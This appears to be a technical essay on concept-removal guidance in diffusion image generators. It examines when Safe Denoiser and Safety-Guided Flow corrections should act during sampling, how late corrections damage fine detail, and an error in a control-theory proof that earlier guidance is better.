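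Spreading the weight over hundreds of references would remove the traces of other images, but fine detail would still be exaggerated. Photo editors sharpen a picture by subtracting a blurred copy of it, and subtracting a smooth average of other pictures has much the same effect on fine detail. At k = 0.24, the power of the fine detail rises by 54 percent. Late damage could therefore look like harsh, oversharpened texture as well as traces of other images, though Kim and colleagues explain only the traces.

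A prompt changes this arithmetic little, because late in sampling the prompted and unprompted estimates share nearly all their detail.

The same agreement explains why ordinary guidance does less harm at this stage. Both of its estimates come from the same noisy image, so their difference shrinks as the image becomes clear, and any detail in that difference fits the picture. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) applied ordinary guidance in one noise range at a time. Guidance at high noise changed the layout most, while guidance at low noise mainly altered local details and gave images close to those made without extra guidance. The difference D − Û need not shrink, because the stored images do not get any closer to the current one and their edges keep falling in the wrong places.

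A perfect unsafe estimate would damage less detail than one computed from a finite reference set. It would average over every unsafe image that could have produced xₜ when noise was added, and late in sampling those images would match the current one in nearly every detail still visible through the noise. For an image of a clothed woman in a room, U would show the same woman in the same room without clothes, so the difference D − U would be concentrated on the clothes. None of the 515 stored images is likely to show that room, so in practice D − U also includes differences in the furniture.

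### How much of a push reaches the finished image

The clean estimate appears twice in the formula for a deterministic step, first on its own and then in the implied noise. If the correction changes D by δ, the first term changes by αₛ δ. The implied noise changes by −(αₜ/σₜ) δ, because the sampler treats whatever the clean estimate does not account for as noise. Adding the two gives

change in xₛ = (αₛ − σₛ αₜ/σₜ) δ

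On the simplest schedule, the bracket is (1 − s) − s(1 − t)/t = (t − s)/t, which is the weight of the clean estimate when the step is written as a weighted average. In the step from 0.10 to 0.08, the first term adds 0.92δ and the noise term subtracts 0.72δ, leaving 0.20δ. In the last step, the sampler adds no noise back, so the full δ remains.

Other schedules follow the same pattern. On the cosine schedule, with αₜ = cos(πt/2) and σₜ = sin(πt/2), the factor is 3 percent for the first of fifty steps, 20 percent for the step from 0.10 to 0.08 and 100 percent for the last step. The simplest schedule differs only in the first of these, which is 2 percent. The way the program applies the correction affects the factor more than the schedule does. If the program replaces the clean estimate but keeps the network's original noise prediction, nothing offsets the push at any step, and on the simplest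 schedule the factor for the step from 0.10 to 0.08 rises from 20 to 92 percent.

The main Safe Denoiser experiments used the DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step. *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* (Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2025) describes one DDPM step as a deterministic step twice as long in log signal-to-noise ratio, followed by noise that undoes half the progress. For the step from 0.10 to 0.08, doubling the length raises the factor from 20 to 36 percent.

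These factors cover only a single step. The output is the final clean estimate, so any earlier correction affects it only by changing the network's later predictions.

How strongly the predictions respond depends on the scale of the pattern. The Gaussian example from the account of layout and texture, in which a wave with f cycles across the picture has power P = 1024/f², allows an exact answer. An ideal deterministic sampler with very small steps rescales each wave from its spread at time s, √((1 − s)²P + s²), to its spread in clean images, √P. A displacement at time s is rescaled by the same ratio. The share of δ that ends up in the finished image is therefore

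((t − s)/t) × √(P / ((1 − s)² P + s²))

| Step | Share entering xₛ | Share in finished image, 1 cycle | 8 cycles | 32 cycles | 128 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 0.98 | 2% | 55% | 8% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 to 0.78 | 2.5% | 11% | 9% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 0.50 to 0.48 | 4% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.20 to 0.18 | 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| 0.10 to 0.08 | 20% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 21% |
| 0.02 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

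The first correction barely changes the noisy image, but later predictions amplify its effect on the broadest pattern by a factor of 27. The noisy image contains little other information about the layout when the first correction is applied, so even a small change strongly affects the layout. The correction's effect on the finest pattern shrinks to a quarter of its original size. By t = 0.10, changes to coarse and fine patterns carry through the remaining steps almost equally.

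The effects of a correction add up across steps. Adding the same correction δ to the clean estimate in all eleven steps from t = 1.0 to 0.78 moves the broadest pattern by about 2.5δ and the finest by 0.07δ. Adding it in the last ten steps moves them by 3.1δ and 2.9δ. Correcting early therefore changes the layout nearly as much as correcting late, but has about a fortieth of the effect on the finest detail.

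The same displacement is also much more noticeable in fine detail, because fine patterns vary so little from one image to another. In the example, the broadest wave has a standard deviation of 32 and the finest has one of 0.25. With δ = 0.1, the late push moves the broadest wave by 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little to notice, and the finest by 1.2. The early push moves the finest wave by only 0.03 standard deviations.

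Early steering does change fine detail, as Guo and colleagues measured in JiT-B, but in this example it replaces one natural texture with another. A real denoiser is more flexible than the Gaussian one. If early steering changes a figure's pose, the network can draw hair and fabric to suit the new pose.

Fresh noise sharpens the contrast between broad and fine patterns. With an ideal DDPM sampler, the first push changes the average finished image by 30 percent of δ for the broadest pattern and by less than 0.01 percent for the finest. The noise can also erase an early push. *Frame Guidance* (2025), a method for steering chosen frames of a generated video, found that guidance influenced neighbouring frames most in the early steps, but that reintroducing noise after each update often washed out the signal. Early updates produced the desired layout when they were deterministic but not when they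 were random. The Safe Denoiser does not re-noise its updates in quite the same way, but the risk of losing an early push is still a reason to repeat it over several early steps.

### Why the remaining steps may keep the pattern

Even after a push at t = 0.10, the network has several steps left in which it could clean up the image. The word "structural" in Kim and colleagues' explanation matters because a denoiser is trained to remove Gaussian noise, which has no pattern. A ghost of another image has connected edges and smooth regions, which the network treats as image content.

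An old denoising method splits an image into small wave-shaped pieces and deletes the weak ones, so it removes energy spread thinly over many pieces but keeps the same energy when it is concentrated in a few. For example, with 10,000 pieces and a cutoff strength of 0.3, random noise with a typical strength of 0.1 in each piece has a total energy of 100, and the method removes nearly all of it. If the same energy is divided equally among 100 pieces that line up along the edge of a shoulder, each has a strength of 1, and the method keeps them all. A trained network is far more complex, but it also has to separate patterns that look like parts of images from patterns that do not.

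Late in sampling the clean estimate hardly changes, so the same references stay nearest and the program subtracts the same edges in the same places at each step. The ghost therefore builds up, whereas random errors would differ from step to step and partly cancel. In the Gaussian example, the repeated subtraction brings the displacement from the last ten steps to almost three times δ.

A ghost can also survive when it is much fainter than the remaining noise. After the step from 0.10 to 0.08, a ghost at 9 percent of full contrast has a strength of about 0.018 in the noisy image, while the noise has a strength of 0.08. The ghost is invisible at any one point, but averaging along an edge 100 points long reduces the noise to 0.008, so the edge stands out. Networks that are good at finding faint edges in noise might therefore be good at preserving ghosts. Nobody appears to have tested this for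 the Safe Denoiser.

*FreqEdit* (2025), an image-editing method, deliberately relies on the late sampling steps to let detail from a stored image into the output. In some models, such as FLUX.1 Kontext, editing a picture many times in a row gradually fills it with noise artefacts. To carry over the original image's cleaner detail, *FreqEdit* mixes the model's direction of movement in the final steps with one constructed from the original. The stored image is an earlier version of the same picture, so its detail mostly fits, whereas the Safe Denoiser's correction subtracts reference images that show other people in other places.

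In Stable Diffusion, the last correction also goes straight to the decoder. Because the decoder is nonlinear, subtracting one latent from another is not the same as subtracting the corresponding images. The ghosts may therefore appear as odd textures or colours that are hard to identify as ghosts by eye.

### What the exact weight would do

So far the argument has taken it for granted that the correction is still on in the last steps. For a safe image, the exact formula would already have turned it off. Take the example with two possible images, −1 (safe, probability 0.9) and +1 (unsafe, probability 0.1), and suppose that the noisy value is −0.5, on the safe side. With αₜ = 1, the exact weight is

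β* = (0.1/0.9) × exp(−(1.5² − 0.5²)/(2σₜ²)) = 0.111 × exp(−1/σₜ²)

With a kernel width of 1 and η = 0.33, the exact and practical weights develop as follows.

| Noise σₜ | Exact weight | Practical weight | Estimate with exact weight | Estimate with practical weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.052 | −1 | −1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.045 | −1 | −1.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.00000001 | 0.045 | −1 | −1.09 |

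At high noise the approximation is quite good, but the practical weight is 22 times too large at σₜ = 0.5 and more than three million times too large at 0.25. A real sample would also have moved closer to −1 by then, making the exact weight even smaller. As the noise decreases, a value of −0.5 is less likely to have come from +1, so the exact weight falls. The kernel's similarity score instead settles near 0.135, because the distance between the two images does not depend on the noise.

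The finished sample therefore ends up at −1.09, a value that does not occur in the data. The size of the error depends heavily on the settings. With the published settings for use with SAFREE, the sample would end up at −1.54, and with those for SLD, at −1.01. Distances in a one-number example are not comparable with distances between latents, so we can't use these figures to predict which combination does more damage to real images.

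The practical weight falls somewhat for an unrelated image. Early on, the clean estimate is close to the average of all images, and its squared distance from a typical reference is some value V. Once the estimate has acquired detail of its own, the squared distance is roughly 2V, and the similarity falls to the square of its earlier value, for instance from 0.5 to 0.25. The exact weight can fall by a factor of millions over the same period. *Safety-Guided Flow* does not have even the smaller decline, because its kernel widens when the references are farther away, so the push continues until the schedule stops it.

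The similarity threshold offers some protection, but a safe image that resembles the references, such as one of a person in a swimsuit, can still exceed it.

For an unsafe image, the exact formula goes wrong in a different way, by magnifying small errors in the network's estimate. At a noisy value of +0.5, the exact weight rises from 0.30 at σₜ = 1 to about 990,000 at σₜ = 0.25, while the difference D − U shrinks to about two millionths. Their product is still −2, which moves the estimate from +1 to −1 as intended. But if the network's estimate is off by 0.00001, the corrected estimate is off by almost 10. *Concept Removal Guidance* notes that practical implementations of such weights limit the estimated probability to keep the calculation stable. This problem would seldom arise if the exact correction had been applied from the start, because it would already have steered the sample towards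 −1.

The practical weight does almost the reverse in the last steps. In this example, when the clean estimate reaches the unsafe image at +1, the similarity is at its maximum, but D − Û is zero, so there is no push. The safe image at −1 receives a push of 0.09, which disturbs it.

Strong early guidance does not follow from the theory either. In pure noise, the exact weight equals the prior odds, 0.11 here. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* likewise explains that the weight stays low while heavy noise makes the content hard to classify, and grows only once the unwanted content becomes likely. In a test on one-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, exact weights reproduced the desired distribution, whereas a constant weight failed completely. The paper cautions that the failure may be less severe in high dimensions, but the result still supports the view that the time limit compensates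 for a poor weight and is not part of the ideal correction.

Sparse repellency provides indirect evidence from real images. It stays available until the end of sampling but acts only inside a fixed radius. Kirchhof and colleagues tracked it through 452 sampling runs and found that only 40 percent still received a push at t = 0.8, and only 21 percent at t = 0.6. The push was usually less than 5 percent as large as the model's own score and never more than 35 percent. They attribute the absence of visible artefacts to the push being small and early. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of timing, because the method also differs in strength and in the shape of its push. Its fidelity scores also fell clearly on Stable Diffusion 3.

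A two-dimensional simulation in *Safety-Guided Flow* gives stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on eight clusters of points arranged in a ring and steered it away from one cluster. Steering through the whole run left some points near the forbidden cluster or distorted its neighbours. Stopping halfway brought the samples closer to the target, reducing the squared Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far the points must move to match it) from 1.009 to 0.937. The difference is small, but these points have no edges or texture, so late guidance can do harm even when there is no image detail to damage. We would expect this if the guidance weight were badly scaled.

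The same paper shows images in which longer guidance windows distort geometry and background as well as fine texture. Structural noise in the final steps cannot easily explain this, because the broad shapes are settled by then. The distortion more likely comes from corrections at intermediate noise levels, where the weight used in practice may already be too large.

Steering to the end seemed to do little harm in one face-generation experiment. Kim and colleagues applied the Safe Denoiser at every step and described the results as visually convincing. They used η = 0.05, which caps the weight at 5 percent. A small weight limits the damage from both ghosts and exaggerated detail, so this result fits either explanation.

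### How an experiment could separate the causes

The usual comparison, between a short window and a long one, changes the content of the push, its strength and the number of steps all at once. A better experiment would confine the correction to the last steps, say from t = 0.2 to 0, and use harmless prompts with the safety threshold off, so that every image receives a push it does not need. A deterministic sampler and fixed starting noise would give each image an unsteered twin. The following changes, one at a time, would then tell the causes apart:

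- Scramble the push so that it keeps its strength at every frequency but loses its connected edges. If the original push does more damage than the scrambled one, structure matters.
- Blur the reference images before averaging them. This removes the ghosts of foreign detail but keeps the exaggeration of the image's own detail.
- Replace the practical weight with the exact one and keep the same references. If the damage disappears, the weight was the main cause.
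- Replace the reference average with a network trained on unsafe images, and keep the size of the push the same. If the damage disappears, the small reference set was to blame.
- Turn the correction off in the final step only.

The exact weight can't be computed for Stable Diffusion, but it could be for a model trained on a small public dataset such as CIFAR-10, because a program can compare each noisy image with all 50,000 training images. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* comes close to this. It removed one class at a time from models trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and reported better safety and image quality than the methods it was compared with. But it combined an estimated weight with a second trained network for the unwanted class, so the gain could come from either.

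Comparing each image with its twin in each frequency band would show better than FID whether the damage is concentrated in fine detail. A texture can differ from its twin and still look natural, so the experiment would also need a measure of naturalness, such as a classifier trained to tell real high-frequency detail from generated detail.

Turning off the correction in the final step is the easiest of these tests, but its result differs between the two worked examples. With two separate images, it removes the whole error, because the network's last prediction returns the sample from −1.09 to −1. In the Gaussian example, where every texture blends gradually into similar ones, it removes only about a third of the displacement of the finest pattern. Real images probably fall between these cases. A network may restore a badly distorted eye, since eyes have a definite shape, but leave a faint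 trace of the error in a patch of grass.

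## How the correction is limited to the early steps

The Safe Denoiser stops correcting the image long before the final step. In the text-to-image tests, Kim and colleagues applied the correction only in the first 11 of 50 steps, those with indices from 1000 down to 780. Even in those steps, the program does not correct an image that already looks safe.

### Two switches on one weight

Both limits act on β(xₜ), the average similarity to the reference images. The user chooses a set C of indices, which Kim and colleagues call critical timesteps, and a threshold βₜ. The weight in the correction is then

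η β(xₜ) if t is in C and β(xₜ) > βₜ, and 0 otherwise

When the weight is zero, the corrected estimate is D(xₜ), and the reference images have no influence on that step. Text-based safeguards, such as SAFREE's filtered prompt and SLD's guidance term, remain in the formula after the window closes, so they are the only protection during the last 39 steps.

The time switch is the same for every image, but the threshold depends on the image and can turn the correction off at one step and on again at the next.

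A fixed threshold also works partly as a time limit. If an unrelated image's similarity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, as in the earlier example, a threshold of 0.4 allows the correction at first and blocks it later. The threshold is not very selective in the first few steps because the clean estimates for a landscape and a nude are both blurry.

Kim and colleagues tested several thresholds, holding each one constant over all steps. As the threshold increased, the attack success rate fell and then rose, staying between about 0.48 and 0.60. This range is consistent with results on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, on which SAFREE alone scored 0.601.

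It is not obvious why correcting every image lets more unsafe ones through than correcting only some. Kim and colleagues say that an intermediate threshold balances effectiveness against computation, but the amount of computation would not affect the attack success rate. The threshold also saves very little computation, because the program has to compute the similarity before applying it. Pushing an image away from the 515 references may sometimes move it towards unsafe content that they do not cover. Chance may also contribute to the difference. The paper gives no error bars, but with 1,000 prompts a rate near 0.5 has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

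The best threshold is hard to reuse in another program. The plot shows thresholds up to 4, but an average of kernel similarities cannot exceed 1, so the code presumably rescales the similarity first. Kim and colleagues call the threshold theoretically derived, but their theorem contains only the weight β*, which changes smoothly and has no cutoff. They acknowledge that the threshold may not be optimal in realistic settings because it assumes access to many unsafe examples.

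### How noisy the image is at index 780

Kim and colleagues state in their main text that the correction belongs at the beginning of sampling. In the appendix that sets the window, they write that they apply it "at these later timesteps", just after explaining that later stages refine fine detail. Here "later timesteps" means high indices, which come first in sampling. *Safety-Guided Flow* gives the same window as t from 1.0 to 0.78. A programmer who took the phrase literally would correct only the last steps, where the damage to detail is greatest.

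A 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses every twentieth index, typically 981, 961, 941 and so on down to 1. The first eleven, from 981 to 781, fall inside the window.

The model's noise schedule determines how much of the image is present at each index. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) gives the share of variance that each of the 1,000 noising steps replaces with fresh noise:

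b = (√0.00085 (1 − i) + √0.012 i)²

where i rises from 0 at the first noising step to 1 at the last. Multiplying together all the factors (1 − b) up to an index gives αₜ², the signal's share of the variance if the clean latents have a variance of 1. At index 780 this is 4.4 percent, so the correction ends while the latent is still about 96 percent noise.

When the correction stops, the broad layout is already readable but the model has produced almost no fine detail. The noise at this point is 4.7 times as strong as the signal, the same ratio as at t = 0.82 on the simplest schedule. In the earlier example with power 1024/f², an ideal estimate at this noise level recovers 98 percent of the power of the broadest pattern, 42 percent at 8 cycles across the picture and 0.3 percent at 128 cycles.

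### The same number in other models

The index 780, or time 0.78, corresponds to different amounts of noise on different schedules. The table gives the signal's share of the variance for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the linear schedule of the ImageNet model in the Safe Denoiser tests, and the simplest schedule. These values again assume clean data with a variance of 1.

| Index | Time | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Linear schedule | Simplest schedule |
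|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1.0 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 800 | 0.8 | 3.7% | 0.15% | 5.9% |
| 780 | 0.78 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 600 | 0.6 | 16% | 2.6% | 31% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 75% | 66% | 94% |

Stable Diffusion's schedule never quite reaches pure noise, and *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* proposes rescaling it so that it does. This small change would cut the signal share at index 780 by about half, to 2.3 percent.

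Stable Diffusion 3 uses the simplest schedule but spaces its steps unevenly. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced the model, argues that a larger image needs more noise to hide its content, because averaging over more pixels cancels more of the noise. The sampler therefore multiplies the ratio of noise to signal at each step by a constant:

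t′/(1 − t′) = 3 t/(1 − t)

Here t is the evenly spaced time and t′ is the time the model uses. The team chose the value 3 for images of 1024 × 1024 pixels after a human preference study.

With this shift, the number of corrected steps depends on how the window in *Safety-Guided Flow* is read. Kim and colleagues use a window from 1.0 to 0.78 for Stable Diffusion 3 without saying whether the numbers refer to the noise level or to the share of steps completed. If they refer to the noise level, the correction applies to about 23 of 50 steps, those above t′ = 0.78. If they refer to the share of steps, it applies only to the first eleven, which bring the image to t′ = 0.91, where the signal share is 0.9 percent.

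The noise level from Stable Diffusion 1.4 must also be adjusted for image size. A latent for a 1024-pixel image is twice as wide and twice as high as one for a 512-pixel image, so by the same averaging argument, the noise must be twice as strong to hide the broadest patterns equally well. The matching cutoff is then t′ = 0.90, which the sampler reaches after about 13 steps. By this measure, setting the cutoff by step count comes closer to the original window than using 0.78 as a noise level.

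In FLUX.1, another text-to-image model, the spacing of noise levels depends on the size of the image. According to *TIDE* (2026), a paper on generating images at higher resolutions, the shift parameter μ rises from 0.5 for 256 image tokens (the patches the network processes) to 1.15 for 4,096. The sampler multiplies the noise ratio by e^μ, so guidance that stops at noise level 0.78 covers about the first 16 of 50 steps for the smaller image and the first 24 for the larger one.

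Moderate changes in the number of steps matter less. With 25 steps instead of 50, Stable Diffusion 1.4 has five steps in the window instead of eleven, but each step is twice as long and applies about twice as much of the correction.

An early window stops working when a model takes only a few steps. With four evenly spaced steps, only the first falls between 1.0 and 0.78, so the program compares the clean estimate with the references once, when the input is pure noise. In a 50-step run, it makes eleven comparisons as the image takes shape. Choi and Yoon (2026) point out in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* that guidance in few-step models has to act at nearly every step. Each correction must also be larger, which tends to move images away from what the model would naturally produce.

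*Safety-Guided Flow* tests its method on two fast generators after retuning the method's window and strength. On an eight-step version of FLUX.1, the attack success rate on 400 MMA-Diffusion prompts fell only from 66.5 to 63.2 percent. On 79 adversarial nudity prompts from the Ring-A-Bell collection, it rose from 64.6 to 72.2 percent, a difference of six images that could be due to chance. On a four-step model, the rate fell from 41.7 to 33.0 percent on the MMA-Diffusion prompts and from 70.9 to 65.8 percent on the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

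With the eight-step model, Choi and Yoon's own method, VESFlow, had rates of 5.2 percent on MMA-Diffusion and 26.6 percent on Ring-A-Bell. VESFlow uses a trained nudity classifier instead of reference images, so timing alone cannot explain the gap. But when Choi and Yoon left out the first of the eight corrections, the Ring-A-Bell rate rose to 58.2 percent. A schedule for a fast model therefore has to include the first step and continue well beyond it.

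### Windows chosen for different tasks

Kim and colleagues used different windows in different experiments, sometimes with the same model.

| Method and test | Model | Window | Strength | Signal share at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Denoiser, unsafe prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1000 to 780 | η = 0.33 or 0.03 | 4.4% |
| Safe Denoiser, removing a class | ImageNet model | 800 to 200 | η = 0.02 | 66% |
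| Safe Denoiser, faces | FFHQ model | all steps | η = 0.05 | no cutoff |
| SGF, main nudity test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.0 to 0.6 | λ = 0.0015 | 16% |
| SGF, starting point for comparing windows | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.0 to 0.8 | λ = 0.03 | 3.7% |
| SGF, diversity | Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.0 to 0.78 | λ = 0.03 or 1 | 7.4% or 0.9% |
| SGF, memorised images | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.0 to 0.8 | λ = 0.03 | 3.7% |
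| SGF, two-dimensional simulation | small flow model | 1.0 to 0.5 | λ = 0.002 | 89% |

SGF also used the window from 1.0 to 0.8 to keep Stable Diffusion from imitating the style of Munch's *The Scream*.

Unlike the others, the ImageNet window leaves out the first fifth of the run. Measured by noise level, though, it begins earlier than the text-to-image window and ends far later, when the image is two-thirds signal. On the ImageNet model's linear schedule, the signal share at index 800 is only 0.15 percent, less than Stable Diffusion 1.4 has at its first step. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet model works on pixels instead of latents, but the window clearly ends late.

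The two nudity settings for SGF differ in strength as well as length. The main test corrected 20 of 50 steps, twice as many as the starting setting in the window comparison, but at a twentieth of the strength per step. Strength multiplied by window length is 0.0006 for the main test and 0.006 for the comparison, so by this measure the main test applied a tenth of the total correction despite its longer window. Because the settings differ in both respects, a cutoff that works at one strength may be too late at another.

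The simulation's cutoff at 0.5 is effectively much later than halfway through the run. A point's position is already 89 percent signal by then, because the eight clusters lie on a ring of radius 4, which makes the data vary far more than the noise.

These choices seem to have been tuned for each task. Kim and colleagues call the Safe Denoiser's window a heuristic, and their original paper does not compare it with other cutoffs in the text-to-image tests. Kim, Kim and Park say in the conference poster for the later method, *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)*, that the early window had no formal justification. *Safety-Guided Flow* offers one, but its windows still vary from task to task.

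### A hard stop or a gradual fade

*Safety-Guided Flow* argues that guidance outside the critical window should "decay to zero". In its experiments, though, the strength λ is constant inside the window and drops to zero at the end. VESFlow has a gradual fade. It changes the model's velocity, which points from the clean image towards the noise, by adding a term proportional to

(t/(1 − t)) × ∇g/(1 − g)

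where g is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the clean estimate is unsafe, and ∇g is the direction in which that probability rises fastest. The sampler moves the image against the velocity, so the added term pushes it away from unsafe content. The factor t/(1 − t) comes from the formula for the velocity, so nobody had to choose a cutoff. It equals the ratio of noise to signal, so it falls from 9 at t = 0.9 to 0.11 at t = 0.1.

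The table compares this fade with a constant push on the clean estimate and with the same push stopped at t = 0.78. It shows how far one step of length 0.02 moves the noisy image, as a percentage of the constant push. The comparison uses the simplest schedule, holds g and ∇g fixed, and scales the fade to match the constant push at t = 0.78.

| Time | Constant push | Hard stop after 0.78 | Gradual fade |
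|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.78 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.50 | 4% | 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0 | 0.08% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0 | 0.01% |

By the last steps, the fade disturbs fine detail almost as little as the hard stop does. It also keeps some protection for an image that turns out unsafe after the hard stop would have ended the correction. If g is 0.98, the factor 1/(1 − g) is 50, so the correction can still be strong at t = 0.2. However, a correction that late may mostly alter texture, because the subject is harder to change by then.

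The factor that fades the correction, t/(1 − t), needs a cap because it grows without bound as t approaches 1. Choi and Yoon cap it by treating any time above 0.95 or 0.99 as that value in the denominator. At the highest strength they tested, on harmless prompts with no filter to exempt them, the looser cap of 0.99 worsened FID from 62.3 to 67.5, while the cap of 0.95 gave 63.6. Leaving out the first correction gave 61.5, so the loss of quality came from correcting too strongly at the very start of sampling.

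## The control-theory argument for steering early

In *Safety-Guided Flow*, Kim and colleagues try to justify the early window with a theorem based on control theory, which engineers use to keep machines such as robots within safe limits. They conclude that a fixed amount of guidance improves safety more when the sampler applies it earlier, and that the guidance can stop after a deadline. The proof of the first conclusion contains an error, and only a weaker version holds. The second conclusion depends on a separate assumption.

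### Barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state of a system. The number is positive if the state is safe, negative if it is unsafe and zero on the boundary. For a robot near a pillar with a radius of 1 metre, h can be the distance to the pillar's centre minus 1, so a robot 1.5 metres from the centre has h = 0.5.

The controller then limits how fast h may fall:

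dh/dτ ≥ −γh

Here τ is time and γ is a constant. With γ = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from half a metre away, at 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres away, and not at all once it touches the surface, so it never enters the pillar. To apply the rule, the controller calculates the rate of change of h as ∇h · (dx/dτ), where ∇h points in the direction in which safety increases fastest and dx/dτ is the robot's velocity.

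Diffusion models can also plan paths for robots. Kim and colleagues note that planners such as SafeDiffuser enforce safety constraints at every sampling step without analysing when they are needed. In image generation, the state is the whole noisy image, and h would have to separate safe images from unsafe ones. Nobody can write down such a function for nudity. *Safety-Guided Flow* assumes one exists and uses it only in the proof, so the program never computes it.

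### The theorem

The theorem measures time forwards, from τ = 0 for pure noise to τ = 1 for the finished image, so τ = 1 − t. The sampler moves the image according to

dx/dτ = v(x, τ) + λ(τ) ∇E(x)

The first term is the model's own motion, called the drift. The second is the push away from the unsafe reference set, with strength λ. (The barrier function h is unrelated to the kernel width h in the earlier formulas.)

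Kim and colleagues make two assumptions about a band around the boundary, where |h| is at most some margin m:

1. The push points towards safety: ∇h · ∇E ≥ μ, for some positive constant μ.
2. The drift has little effect on safety: |∇h · v| ≤ L|h|.

The second assumption allows less drift across the boundary as the image approaches it, and none on the boundary itself. Kim and colleagues call this a strong assumption. L can vary with time, but a constant L keeps the formulas short.

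From these assumptions the proof derives dh/dτ ≥ Lh + μλ. Solving this inequality up to a deadline T gives

h(T) ≥ e^(LT) h(0) + μ ∫₀ᵀ e^(L(T − u)) λ(u) du

According to Theorem 2, if the right-hand side is at least m, the image is safe by a margin of at least m at the deadline. The integral weights the guidance by e^(L(T − u)), which is largest at the start.

The weighting makes sense for an image on the unsafe side of the boundary. The drift can carry the image further from the boundary, at a speed that increases with distance. An early push stops that distance from growing.

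With L = 2 and a deadline of 0.4, a unit of push at the start has e^0.8, or about 2.2, times the effect of a unit at the deadline. Suppose that μ = 1, the image starts at h = −0.1 and the required margin is 0.1. By the theorem's formula, a total push of 0.145 is enough if the sampler applies it all at the start, 0.211 if it spreads the push evenly, and 0.323 if it applies it all at the deadline.

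The advantage depends entirely on L, which Kim and colleagues do not estimate for any model. If L were zero, timing would make no difference. The theorem also applies to any deadline, so a user can't rely on it to choose between stopping at t = 0.78 and t = 0.6.

### The error in the proof

The second assumption guarantees only that ∇h · v is at least −L|h|. When h is negative, −L|h| equals Lh, which is what the proof uses. When h is positive, it equals −Lh, and the correct inequality is

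dh/dτ ≥ −Lh + μλ

This is the robot controller's rule with an added push. On the safe side, the drift may reduce the margin, and it has the longest time to act on margin gained early. A push at time u therefore has weight e^(−L(T − u)), which is smallest at the start. With L = 2 and a deadline of 0.4, a unit of push at the start counts 0.45 times as much as one at the deadline.

A one-dimensional example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let h = x, let the drift be −2|x|, and let the push always point in the positive direction with μ = 1. Both assumptions hold with L = 2. Suppose x starts at −0.1 and an almost instant push totaling 0.145 moves it to 0.045. By the theorem, x should be at least 0.1 at time 0.4, but the drift shrinks it to 0.020.

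The table compares the total push needed to reach a margin of 0.1 according to the theorem's formula with the total needed under the worst drift the assumptions allow.

| When the sampler pushes | Total push, theorem's formula | Total push, worst allowed drift |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 0.145 | 0.323 |
| Evenly until the deadline | 0.211 | 0.243 |
| All at the deadline | 0.323 | 0.323 |
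| Half at the start, half at the deadline | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Pushing only at the start or only at the deadline takes x outside the band, where the last column assumes the same drift. In the worst case, pushing only at the start takes as much control effort as pushing only at the deadline. The plan that takes the least effort immediately pushes the image to the boundary, where the drift is zero, and adds the safety margin at the end.

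A weaker result survives. An image that starts on the unsafe side, and stays within the band, reaches the boundary by the deadline if

μ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−Lu) λ(u) du ≥ |h(0)|

Here early pushes do have more effect. In the example, reaching the boundary takes a push of 0.1 at the start or 0.223 at the deadline, again a ratio of 2.2. The drift cannot then carry the image back across the boundary. So under these assumptions, earlier guidance is better for getting an image out of the unsafe region, but not for giving it a margin of safety.

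Even this weaker result may not apply to the first sampling steps. The assumptions cover only the band around the boundary, so the starting noise would have to lie inside that band for the result to apply from the start. Kim and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that an image that has reached the unsafe region must already be fairly clean, and that the drift is weak near the end of sampling. If images reach the band only near the end, the theorem does not apply to the steps from t = 1.0 to 0.78.

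The appendix also includes a converse meant to show when guidance is too weak to succeed. Its proof needs an upper bound on how much guidance improves safety, but the first assumption gives only a lower bound.

The error is in the 2 March 2026 version of the paper, which the team prepared after peer review. The poster for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the theorem with the same weighting. On the poster, Kim and colleagues write that "Earlier guidance is provably better" and that their analysis turns the heuristic schedule into a theoretical guarantee. In the conference abstract, they make the somewhat weaker claim that the analysis serves to "justify the existence of a critical time window". The part of the result that still holds supports neither a guarantee nor a particular window.

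### Switching the guidance off

Theorem 2 covers safety only at the deadline. To argue that guidance can stop there, Kim and colleagues also assume that, from the deadline onwards, the unguided model never turns a safe image into an unsafe one. They consider this reasonable because the model makes only fine-grained changes near the end of sampling.

The limit on drift already implies this if it holds until the end of sampling. It allows no drift at h = 0, so an unguided image can never cross the boundary in either direction. But if the limit also held from the start, the share of unsafe images would equal the share of starting noise that h classifies as unsafe.

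The ring of eight clusters in *Safety-Guided Flow* shows that this depends on where the boundary lies. Suppose the boundary is a circle around the forbidden cluster with a radius of 1.2, which is three times each cluster's standard deviation of 0.4. Only about 0.1 percent of the starting noise falls inside the circle, but an accurate unguided model would put about 12 percent of its finished samples there. The drift must therefore carry samples across the boundary, which violates the assumption.

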